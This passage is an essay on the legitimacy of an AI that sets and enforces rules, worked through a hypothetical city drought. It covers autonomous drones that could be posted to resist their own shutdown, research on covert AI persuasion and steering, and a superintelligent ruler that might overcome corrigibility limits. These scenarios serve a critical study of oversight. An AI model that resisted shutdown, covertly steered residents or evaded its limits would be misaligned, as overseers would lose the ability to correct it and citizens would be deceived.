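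The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a 30 November memo aims for initial operations by 1 October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create the command without Congress, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and its special budget and purchasing powers may need a new law. Support in Congress looks weak, judging by Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The command's approved mission is largely to build and supply unmanned systems, so it would not by itself put them all under one person's orders. Forethought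 most wants to prevent such one-person control, and recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup (a later section covers shared control).

The United States and China have both endorsed a narrow form of human control. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the Geneva talks in 2022, China proposed defining unacceptable autonomous weapons as those that are lethal, work without any human control, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and change their own behaviour through learning. If a weapon must meet all five conditions to count as unacceptable, adding an off switch would be enough to exempt it.

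### Whether anyone could call off the machines

An operator with a remote control can refuse to fire if the picture is clear and there is time to think. With autonomous weapons, people can refuse only earlier, when they design, buy or activate the machine. After that, whether it holds fire depends on what its designers built in.

If the city cut the power to the chargers, the drones would be on the ground within half an hour, but whoever commands the drones could post them around the chargers to prevent this. This is the only enforcement channel that could use force to resist its own withdrawal. A shutdown command helps only if the people who hold it are not the ones giving the drones orders. The city also needs police officers who still know how to guard a water main.

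A shooting cannot be undone, so the farmer has to be able to object before the machine uses force. A machine could do better than a guard. A frightened guard may shoot first, but a drone has no life to protect, so it can hover, film the number plate and let the tanker leave. The city can then take the farmer to court. Whether a drone does this depends on its instructions, which residents would need to see in advance.

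People learned what happened inside South Korea's chain of command because officers testified. A drone's record might be more complete than an officer's memory, but the commander would keep it, so it would be independent evidence only if somebody outside the command could read it. Protesters have also been able to talk to soldiers and guess from their faces whether they would shoot, which they could not do with a drone.

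## Persuasion, and acceptance that the AI itself produces

A fine, a closed valve or an armed drone can stop the pool owner from filling the pool, but the owner will still want to fill it. The AI governor could instead try to persuade the household that it should keep to 300 litres. If this worked, the city would hardly need inspectors. Persuasion could also change what people think of the AI itself, which the other channels do only indirectly.

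### Reasons, steering and deception

The AI could write to each household separately, telling a gardener which plants survive on bathwater and a parent that the children's hospital draws on the same reservoir. It could influence the assistants people consult, so that someone who asks whether the limit is fair gets an answer that supports the limit. Or it could select the news people see, showing them more pictures of dried mud and fewer reports about leaking mains. Engel calls managing public perception a classic task of government and notes that AI could personalise it.

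*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Steering falls between the two. It influences people by choosing what they see, without telling them anything false. Suppose the reservoir is 31% full. If the AI tells a family this and links to the gauge, it is giving a reason. If it repeats the figure every day and never mentions that a fifth of the city's water leaks from its pipes, it is steering. If it says the reservoir is 15% full, it is deceiving them.

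Tailoring reasons to each audience can easily become a way of steering people. Engel warns that parties could use AI to hide part of their programme from voters who would dislike it. The city could likewise tell one district that the limit protects the hospital and another that it keeps bills down. Both statements might be true, but the city would have told neither district that the golf course is exempt.

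Tailoring messages to individuals seems to make them only a little more persuasive. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a large 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in which personalising arguments had a small effect compared with the choice of model, training or rhetorical strategy. Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found that customised messages were not much more persuasive than one generic message. The greater danger may be that residents who each get a different letter can't easily compare letters.

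An AI can shift people's opinions without anyone intending it. In the experiments described in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with a language model did so even when the model had no instructions to persuade. The evidence on news selection is less alarming. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that giving Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election changed what they saw but did not measurably change their political attitudes.

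### AI against expert human persuaders

The most thorough test of AI persuasion so far is Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

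| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, done an average of eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations.

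The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all human and AI persuaders, more claims went with a larger shift in opinion, whether or not the claims were accurate. Whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). So a false explanation of the water limit might convince people about as well as a true one.

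When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group's, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

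A 14-minute conversation can therefore change what people do, at least when the action is a small one. An earlier study, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), found that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If water use works the same way, the AI would do best with households that already want to save water but haven't started. It might convince the pool owner that the drought is serious but fail to stop them from filling the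 pool.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Those participants had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

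Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an open attempt at persuasion. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also argues that the laboratory results have not carried over to the real world. Simon thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

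The covert effect may be small partly because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. In a drought, they would ask about gardens, laundry and bills all the time. Still, if the results carried over to the city exactly, covert argument in every household's assistant for eight weeks would win over about 10,000 of the million households. Open conversations with 48,000 households would win over as many (21% of 48,000 is about 10,000).

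Unlike an ordinary chatbot, an AI governor could also require any household that exceeds the water limit to discuss the drought with it before the valve reopens, much as some countries send speeding drivers on a course. People's unwillingness to listen would then no longer protect them from its attempts at persuasion.

Neither study measured obedience or tested an authority arguing for its own rule. The chatbots had no part in making the policies they argued about and could not fine anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues list compliance with public health policy among the higher-stakes outcomes that need study. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) write in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research of this kind does not examine whether people regard persuasion by AI as legitimate.

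An authority might be less convincing if it has an interest in the outcome. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot meant to persuade them weakened its effect on all 60 policy issues tested, whereas a label alone did little. But people may not bother to argue with a machine. In research described in Tomaino (2026), *From People to Prompts*, participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it. An AI that also sets the limit might discourage argument even more.

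### The critical theory principle

The philosopher Bernard Williams argues in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that a state must offer everyone it coerces a justification that goes beyond its power to coerce them. An AI governor that explains the water limit therefore does something Williams requires. But under his critical theory principle, a person's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance.

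Without this condition, the justification would be circular. The AI would be permitted to enforce the limit because residents accept its authority, and they would accept its authority because the AI persuaded them to. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) reads the principle as a test of how people came to their belief.

The principle is hard to reconcile with defining legitimacy as whatever the public recognises as rightful. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses roughly this definition. On that definition alone, an AI that talked every resident into approval would be fully legitimate. The article avoids this result by also requiring reasons that ordinary people can understand and a real chance to contest decisions.

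Williams admits that it is hard to say when power has "produced" a belief. Democracies make children go to school, where they learn that democracy is a good form of government. If their later acceptance didn't count, hardly any state would be legitimate. One reply uses a narrower wording that Aytac quotes from Williams's earlier book, in which a belief loses its support when power is the *sole* reason for holding it. Pupils in a free country also hear from parents, newspapers and opposition parties, and some conclude that the textbook was wrong. Another reply is to ask whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. Newey attributes this test to Williams in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*. The question is reasonable, but it can't be tested by experiment.

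Honest public information is an easier case. If more people accept the limit after the city publishes the reservoir level, they do so because the water is low, even though the city used its power to fund the gauge. They would have reached the same view if a university had published the figure. The case becomes harder if the city publishes only the true figures that favour its policy.

The case is less clear when the AI is right. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes conversations in which an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. The effect was about as large when the AI had no instruction to persuade and supplied only facts and counterarguments. It was also about as large when participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. It seems odd to disregard what people believe after hearing good evidence just because an AI presented it.

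The best reply is that residents may have good reason to believe the city needs a water limit of 300 litres, but this would support only the limit. It would not entitle the AI to set limits and punish people who exceed them. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about false claims adds a further difficulty. If residents would have been just as convinced by a wrong figure, their agreement is poor evidence that the figure is right. The same is true of patients who trust a doctor, but they can ask another doctor.

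Aytac objects that the principle rules out too much. People may support a state because its treatment of others is part of their identity, without having been coerced or indoctrinated. In the drought, a poor district might come to support the AI because it closes valves in the villas. The AI's power produced this support, but nobody dominated the people who give it. Aytac would narrow the principle to acceptance that comes from domination, including its subtle forms. For an AI governor, the main question would then be whether it controlled what people could find out, rather than whether its actions influenced their opinions, which they always will.

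### Why persuasion affects legitimacy directly

Fines, valves and drones first change what people do. Residents can comply and still think the AI has no right to set limits, and they can say so in surveys, at elections or to their neighbours. Persuasion can change that opinion. If 70% of residents call the limit fair after a year of fines, the council has learned something about the limit, but if they say so after a year of messages from the AI, it may have learned only that the messages work. Perceived legitimacy would have risen in both cases, but the second rise would be much weaker evidence that the AI has a right to govern.

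### What people could find out for themselves

Residents can refuse persuasion by closing the app or disagreeing, unless the AI makes them listen. The companies that supply assistants could also refuse to carry the AI's arguments, although Hackenburg and colleagues warn that deciding which positions a model will argue for is itself a form of power. This channel looks easier to withdraw from than most, because the effects of a conversation largely wear off within months. But if support for the limit depended on constant messages, it would fade when they stopped, and the city would need another way to explain the limit.

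Persuasion is harder to contest because there is no decision to appeal. A resident can dispute a fine of 42 euros, but not a change in their own opinion that they never noticed. The city could keep a public archive of every version of every message, so that a journalist could spot the omission of the golf course. It could also require the AI to say when it is trying to persuade. A short warning gives some protection, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

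Independent belief depends most on whether people ever learn that the AI was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an assistant ended by arguing for a wrong answer. Participants agreed with it 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% after reading a fixed hint. Those who had received feedback on earlier questions agreed with the wrong answer in 67% of conversations when the assistant had a helpful record, and less often when its record was unhelpful. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference to how persuasive it was.

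In the drought, residents would get some feedback by looking at the reservoir, but they couldn't check a forecast that, unless the limit keeps falling, the city will run dry in August. If the limit does fall and the city doesn't run dry, the AI can say that the limit worked, and it may be right. To check, residents would need a rival forecast from hydrologists who have their own gauges and don't owe their jobs to the AI.

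Checking several sources would not help a resident if the city's app, an assistant and the news all got their figures from the AI. Real people's views can also mislead if the AI selects which ones to show. Fulay's display, which made people more accepting of decisions they opposed, asked each user to explore three participants whom the software had chosen for their distinct views. With a different selection rule, it could have shown three neighbours who all liked the water limit.

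One reason Williams gives for free speech is that citizens and others need to know whether the state is meeting its duty to justify itself. For the city, this means protecting the people who can contradict the AI, including those who turn out to be wrong. The AI might regard their mistakes as harmful to the drought campaign, and could have good evidence that the mistakes led some households to use more water. But if it could silence people for that reason, residents could not tell whether it was silencing only mistaken claims.

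## Whether an AI could have the right to enforce

Suppose the AI's messages have worked, and most of the city now thinks the AI is entitled to set water limits. The swimming pool's owner still disagrees and asks what gives a computer program the right to close the valve. The city can't answer that most people accept the AI's authority, because the majority could be wrong. If a neighbour took 42 euros from the owner's bank account as punishment for filling the pool, it would be theft, so a city that does the same is claiming a right that the neighbour lacks. Philosophers disagree about where such a right comes from, and therefore about whether an AI could have it.

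### Decisions that people cannot understand

The best-known argument against government by algorithm comes from the philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*. It has three steps:

1. A public decision-making procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

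Danaher thinks people need to know more than what a system is for. Taxpayers may know that a program looks for likely tax evaders, but they should also be able to examine and dispute the factors it uses, because an authority that coerces people without allowing this does not treat them as equals. Danaher fears that public decision-making will come to resemble Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns goods to any shelf that has room. The workers know that this saves space, but they can't find anything without the software's directions.

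Engineers could build systems that people understand, but Danaher doubts they will, because companies and governments keep their systems secret, machine learning produces rules that programmers often can't explain, and each new program interacts with many others. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* is more hopeful, because many systems use simple models such as decision trees, and there are promising ways to explain individual outputs of the complicated ones. But a simple model doesn't help if the authority hides it, as the Dutch state did with SyRI.

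A deeper objection, from Volkov's *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), is that opacity makes a ruler illegitimate only because opaque government leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations to the public. For example, a minister who hides the reason for a water limit wrongs the residents because ministers owe them reasons. An AI ruler does not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so Volkov thinks the standards for human rulers apply to it with less force. Volkov concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need a better argument, not that such rule is legitimate.

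One reply is that the people behind the AI systems now in public use do have obligations. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, following Lazar, holds that whoever designs and deploys such a system owes the public enough reasons for a reasonable person to determine that they are governed legitimately. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. On this view, a council wrongs the family of eight if it enforces limits it can't explain, whatever the AI itself owes them.

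Another reply does not depend on any claim about the AI's obligations. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* argues that decisions serve public interests when they belong to a community of practice, roughly a group of people who share standards for making them. An opaque model separates decisions from any such community.

Volkov's objection is strongest against an AI with nobody behind it. But if that AI can't owe its subjects anything, that also seems a reason to deny it the right to rule them, since public office normally comes with duties. Babies have rights without duties, but those rights protect them and don't let them give orders.

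### Knowing best

The AI's defenders could say that it simply knows better than anyone else how much water the city can spare. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the general form of this argument:

1. Political questions have true answers.
2. Only a small elite knows them.
3. If political questions have true answers, those who know them should rule.
4. The elite should therefore rule.

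The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule. In a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online journal Cato Unbound, he called the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being correct gave people the authority to rule, we would have to settle whether Catholicism is true before we could say whether Catholics may rule everyone else. Estlund thinks expertise justifies political authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken. Some reasonable citizens might suspect that economists share an unnoticed bias, and Estlund thinks this doubt is enough to defeat the economists' claim to rule, even if the suspicion is mistaken.

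Caplan replied in Cato Unbound that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us", and that general acceptability comes close to a circular defence of democracy. Mulligan argues that Estlund's objections to rule by the knowledgeable would also defeat democracy and every other plausible arrangement. Estlund accepts, in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), that majorities boss people too and that some bosses are legitimate. The best reply for Estlund is probably that majority rule ranks nobody's judgement above anyone else's, whereas rule by economists treats all other citizens as worse judges.

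This answer works less well against an AI, because rule by an AI would put all citizens in the same position. But people choose how to train the AI, and a reasonable citizen may suspect them of the same hidden bias. Much of a water policy is also a moral choice. The AI may know best how much water is left, but that doesn't settle whether family gardens should dry out before the golf course.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, defends what he calls the service conception, on which expertise can sometimes give authority. On this view, an authority is legitimate for a person if they do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Suppose a household wants to use no more than its fair share, and guesses that this is 450 litres when it is really 300. If the household follows the AI's limit, it will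 do what it already wanted to do, without needing to understand the calculation.

This authority has limits. It can differ from person to person, so a hydrologist who can work out the right figure may have no reason to defer to the AI. It also doesn't cover matters that people should decide for themselves, even badly, such as whom to marry. And Raz requires that people be able to know that the authority is legitimate, which residents couldn't know if their only forecasts came from the AI. Placani (2021) criticises this condition.

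Even where the AI has this authority, enforcement needs a further argument. I might have good reason to follow my doctor's diet, but the doctor may not lock my fridge. The city has a better case for the valve than the doctor has for the lock, because the pool owner is using water that other people need. The service conception explains why the owner should keep to 300 litres, and the harm to others could justify making the owner do so. Neither explains why the AI, rather than some other enforcer, should do it.

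### A kind ruler whom nobody can check

Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, holds that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, even if that person never uses it. The standard example is a slave who can do as they please, but only because a kind master lets them.

On this argument, people are free only if nobody has this unchecked power over them. An AI that controls every valve and that no one can overrule has such power, so its subjects are unfree however generous their water limit is. Better training could make the AI kinder, but it would not answer the objection.

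One reply is that domination by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad, as Luck (2025) argues in *Freedom, AI and God*. Many religious people believe they live under a God with unlimited power and don't regard this as a misfortune. But believers usually think God's goodness is certain, and nobody could reasonably think the same of software.

Lazar rejects Pettit's idea of liberty for a different reason. Nobody can eliminate every possibility of domination, and Lazar doubts that trying would be desirable, so on his view liberty should mean protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. The two views can lead to different verdicts. Suppose an AI that no one can overrule wrongly cuts off 100 of the city's million households a year, while a council that voters can remove wrongly cuts off 1,000. People are freer under the AI if only the risk of wrongful interference matters, but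 on Pettit's view they are freer under the council, as long as voters really control it.

I find Lazar's account of liberty more plausible, but it does not justify giving an AI the right to enforce. Lazar thinks unaccountable power also violates people's equality and their right to shape their society together, and a lower error rate would not fix either problem.

### What the power is for, how it is used and who holds it

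Lazar's three conditions for proper power, mentioned in the first section, concern what its holder uses it for, how they use it, and who they are. An AI governor could do well on the first two by setting a limit that protects the city, publishing its rules, applying them consistently and correcting its mistakes. Lazar thinks it would also have to meet the third, though some philosophers think the first two are enough. He gives the example of the Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's decisions about what users may post. Its rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but in Lazar's view it has no authority to govern because Facebook alone decided to create it.

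Lazar concludes that authority has to come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures. Residents disagree about gardens and golf courses, and anyone who settles the matter without their authorisation claims a higher standing than theirs and keeps them from shaping the terms of their shared life. The family of eight also has less of a complaint about an honest error if it had a say in who sets the limits than if somebody had imposed the system on it, provided the authority takes proper care.

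Lazar allows an exception for grave emergencies, when unaccountable power may be the only way to prevent something worse. The burst main described earlier might justify an AI cutting the limit without asking anyone, but a three-year drought would not, because there is time to hold a vote.

On Lazar's view, it is hard to say which community has to agree. If the city draws its water from a river, the towns downstream are also affected but have no vote in the city. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) also holds that those subject to authority must confer it, and adds that representative institutions should speak for the various communities an AI system affects. It would also give people a right to withhold obedience from a system that oversteps its bounds, but the valve would leave them no way to use that right.

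### Whether built-in norms coerce people

Companies already build norms into AI assistants without asking the public. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that this is flawed when a company writes the norms itself, because the system is opaque and its principles do not come from a political community. It is less clear that the people who use these assistants are coerced.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss an assistant that refuses to buy meat but doesn't claim the authority to tell its user what to eat. Their test is close to the earlier one for incentives, in that the refusal is coercive only if the user can't easily get meat some other way. The coercer would then be whoever chose the assistant's norms, with the AI as their instrument, though Lazar thinks the model exercises some power of its own.

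Steingrüber and Baum say that anyone who argues that the public should choose these norms because this prevents wrongful coercion has to show four things: that built-in norms can coerce people, that this coercion is unjustified as things stand, that a democratic procedure can justify it, and that leaving the choice to experts can't solve the problem. They find difficulties with all four. For example, experts could avoid coercing anyone if people always had several assistants with different norms to choose from.

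Competition would not help the pool owner, who has only one water supply, like Hayek's settlers in the oasis. Someone therefore has to justify the coercion. Steingrüber and Baum mention a way of doing so without a vote, which is to weigh up rival moral views by how likely each is to be right. Suppose experts are 60% confident that every household should get the same amount of water and 40% confident that larger families should get more. On a scale of 0 to 10, a uniform limit might score 10 on the first view and 2 on the second, while a limit adjusted for family size scores 7 and 10. The expected scores are

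0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 for the uniform limit

0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.2 for the adjusted limit

The experts would therefore choose the adjusted limit, even though they think the other view is more likely to be right. An AI could do this calculation for every policy in the city. But someone has to supply the 60% estimate, and a resident who put it at 95% would get the opposite answer. People would then disagree about the estimates, and the method doesn't settle who may decide them.

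A vote has a similar problem. Its rules, such as one person one vote, are themselves moral assumptions that some people may reasonably reject, so it is unclear what justifies them. People who disagree deeply may also agree on very little. Nearly everyone in the city could accept that the taps mustn't run dry and still disagree about whether to water the golf course.

### How long a vote could last

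Despite these problems, a fair vote is the most promising source of authority for an AI governor. Suppose residents vote 60% to 40% to let the AI set and enforce water limits. The vote would give the AI little authority if the AI had run the campaign, because support produced by its own messages would fail Williams's critical theory principle. The majority also could not use the vote to take away the basic rights of the other 40%.

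It would also have to be clear what people had voted for. *Artificial Persons* (2026) points out that an AI system might copy itself at will and merge with its copies, so it may be unclear how many persons it contains. Voters who elect a mayor know who will hold the office, but if a company replaces the AI's model a year after the vote, it is hard to say whether the city's choice still applies. The safest rule would be to authorise a particular version for a particular task, and to vote again after any major change.

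A vote also becomes less representative over time. If new voters replace 2% of the electorate each year, then after 20 years at least a third of the electorate will have had no say in the decision. Constitutions bind people who never voted for them too, but those people can usually amend them. So on Lazar's view the authorisation has to be revocable, because a vote that gave the AI power forever would leave later residents with no say in who governs them.

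Ancient Rome had a strict version of this. In an emergency it could appoint a dictator with full authority for at most six months, and only to preserve the existing order. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) attributes the institution's success partly to the fact that other Romans could punish a dictator who stayed on. The limits later failed when Sulla became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

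Time limits also fail when the ruler controls those who decide on renewal. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 was due to expire after four years. By 1937 the parliament contained only Hitler's supporters, and it renewed the act that year and again in 1939. A council that has lost its hydrologists could renew the AI's mandate just as automatically, because it would lack the expertise to judge the AI's work.

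Central banks show that voters can tolerate a good deal of distance from power. Elected politicians leave interest rates to unelected experts because politicians would be tempted to cut rates before elections. But the experts publish their minutes, testify to legislators and can lose their posts when their terms end. Rost stresses that legislators, with help from their own economists, can tell whether the bank is meeting its inflation target. Some central banks are still hard to rein in. The European Central Bank's mandate, for example, is set in treaties that can be changed only if every member state agrees.

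Courts are even further from the voters, and in some countries judges serve for life. Part of what makes this acceptable is that they depend on others to carry out their rulings. Alexander Hamilton defended life tenure for American judges in 1788 partly by arguing that the judiciary had neither force nor will, only judgement. An AI governor that both set the limit and closed the valves would combine a judge's independence with the power of the police, and neither courts nor central banks offer a precedent for that.

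Courts have also had to decide how much authority to give software. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court required warnings about the program's limitations but did not make the company that developed it disclose how it worked, which the company kept as a trade secret.

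These comparisons suggest that the city should authorise the AI for a fixed period, perhaps two or three summers, long enough to judge its record. The authorisation should then lapse unless a majority of the council votes to renew it. If the council had to revoke it instead, the AI would stay in charge whenever the council was too busy or too divided to act. The city would also need another way to run the water supply in case the authorisation ended.

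### Rulers far more capable than the ruled

Everything so far assumes that people can still judge how well the AI is doing. Rost considers a case where they can't, in which a superintelligent system, far more capable than any human institution, has a limited task such as checking compliance with treaties. Other institutions keep all their other powers, can override the system and must periodically reauthorise it. Rost also assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job, and tests the arrangement against six conditions. Failing any one of them makes the arrangement inadequate.

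| Condition | What it requires | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for decisions | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can examine, question and penalise the system | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its decisions | Fails, and needs new theory |
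| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government can't | Fails, but better design might fix it |
| Resilience | Government still works if the system breaks down | Fails, but better design might fix it |

The AI would fail on subsidiarity gradually. A city whose AI had managed the water well might ask it to run the electricity too, then let it take over the hospitals in a crisis, and every step could be democratic. An independent court that enforced the limits of the AI's mandate might prevent this. The AI would fail on resilience because everything would depend on one system, and using several AIs that check one another might solve that.

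Rost thinks no such design would fix the other two failures. A superintelligent system would be useful because it could reason in ways people can't, and they couldn't assess that reasoning even with full access to it. By contrast, a diligent citizen can follow a 200-page court judgment, though it is hard to read. People also could not effectively contest the decisions of a system that outperforms them at everything, so on Pettit's account it would dominate them.

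Corrigibility is puzzling because the system would have to accept limits that it could overcome. Its makers might train it to do so, but nobody knows how to guarantee that the training would work. They could also try to build limits that no amount of intelligence could get around, but nobody has shown how. Rost leaves open that the system might reason for itself that it governs better if people trust it, and accept limits for that reason.

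Rost attributes the failures to an assumption that theories of government have always made, that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. When a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor or appoint a new one, so one check can make up for another. Rost argues that these checks would fail together under a superintelligence, because each depends on people's ability to judge the ruler's performance.

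One objection is that Rost's conditions come from democratic theory, so a ruler beyond human understanding was bound to fail them. Rost answers that the same conditions give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing fairly well and algorithmic sentencing partly failing. This shows that the test isn't rigged in general, but the verdict on superintelligence may still depend on the theory, and someone who cares only about results could reject the legitimacy condition. Rost's better reply, to that person, is that people need measures of success to judge by results, and a superintelligence might be the only one able to tell whether those measures are any good.

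I think the claim about comparable minds is partly right. Parents govern small children, and legal guardians make decisions for adults with severe dementia, though the minds involved are far from comparable. This is acceptable because someone else, such as a court, can check on the guardian. Most voters couldn't judge an interest rate decision, and they rely on economists who can. So not everyone who is ruled has to understand the ruler's decisions, as long as someone independent can. For a superintelligence, that someone might have to be another AI, and people would then have to know whether to trust the second AI.

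Checking a decision is also often much easier than making it. Residents couldn't calculate the best limit for a million households, but they can see whether the reservoir lasted until the rain came, and hydrologists can estimate whether a looser limit would also have worked. Rost similarly suggests confining such a system to areas where people can assess the outcomes. Under that restriction, an AI could manage a city's water for a few years at a time but couldn't run the city's economy under a fifty-year plan, because the people who had voted for the plan would be old or dead before anyone could tell whether it had been a mistake.

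## Appeals for the person affected

A vote every few summers lets residents judge the AI's overall record, but it doesn't help the family of eight who will run out of water this afternoon. They need someone to review their case and change the result. Robodebt's victims and Uber's drivers also had ways to object, so an appeal process must not only exist but work at every stage, from the first notice to the last refund.

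### From the notice to the repair

The family can appeal only if they know a decision has been made. If the water pressure drops, or 42 euros leave their account under a reference number, they may spend a week phoning the plumber or the bank. A useful notice states the decision, the rule behind it, whether a computer made it, and where to object. Governments often fail to give even general notice that they automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that Australia's information commissioner examined 23 agencies legally allowed to automate decisions, and only four disclosed that they did so. One agency stated that it did not use AI without human oversight, while a program calculated the fees in its online portal. The statement may be true, because a fee calculator need not be AI, but it would not help a customer who was charged the wrong fee.

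The notice also has to give reasons that the family can use. "You exceeded your limit" is accurate, but they already know how much water they used. "Your limit is 300 litres because the register lists two residents" shows them the mistake at once. People tend to find a decision fairer when they get reasons, so a city could send the vaguer letter, keep most people content and receive fewer appeals.

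If the city takes four weeks to answer the family's appeal, winning will help them little unless the city suspends the measure in the meantime. But the pool owner could then get four weeks of extra water by filling in a form. The city can easily suspend fines, because it can wait for its money. For the valve, it could allow each household that appeals 50 litres a day for every person the household says lives there, if that is more than its current limit. The family of eight would get 400 litres a day. If 10,000 households falsely claimed eight residents, they would use an extra million litres a day, a third of one percent of the city's total, and the city could fine them later for the false statement.

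An appeals process also has to settle who loses when evidence is missing. Robodebt put the burden of proof on people who no longer had their old payslips. A fairer approach would have each side prove what it can most easily show. The city would prove that the meter works and that it applied the rule correctly, and the family would prove that eight people live there. A flag from the detector should not be enough on its own, since about a third of the households it flags are innocent.

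The reviewer needs the authority to change the result. In Australian aged care, reviewers can apparently correct an answer on the form but not a funding level they think is too low. The reviewer also needs information and time. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues that reviewers should have guaranteed access to material about the system itself when a single decision can't be understood without it. It also recommends setting short, published deadlines and not treating silence as a refusal. The city could go further and apply the family's claimed limit if nobody answers within a day. Then hiring too few reviewers would hurt the city rather than the family.

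Repairing the harm takes more than returning the fines. If the family's rent payment bounced, they owe the bank a charge and perhaps the landlord a late fee. The city also has to delete the false violations from its records, or the detector may rank them as repeat offenders next month.

The family's success should also help everyone with the same problem. Suppose 3,000 other large families have an outdated entry in the register. If each has to notice the error and appeal, many never will, and reviewing all 3,000 cases would take 6,000 hours at two hours each. The city could instead search for addresses with more schoolchildren than registered residents and correct all of those entries. The search would take little work, but it requires linking school and housing records, and a Dutch court stopped SyRI over that kind of linking. Writing to every household to ask how many people live there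 would take longer but avoid that problem.

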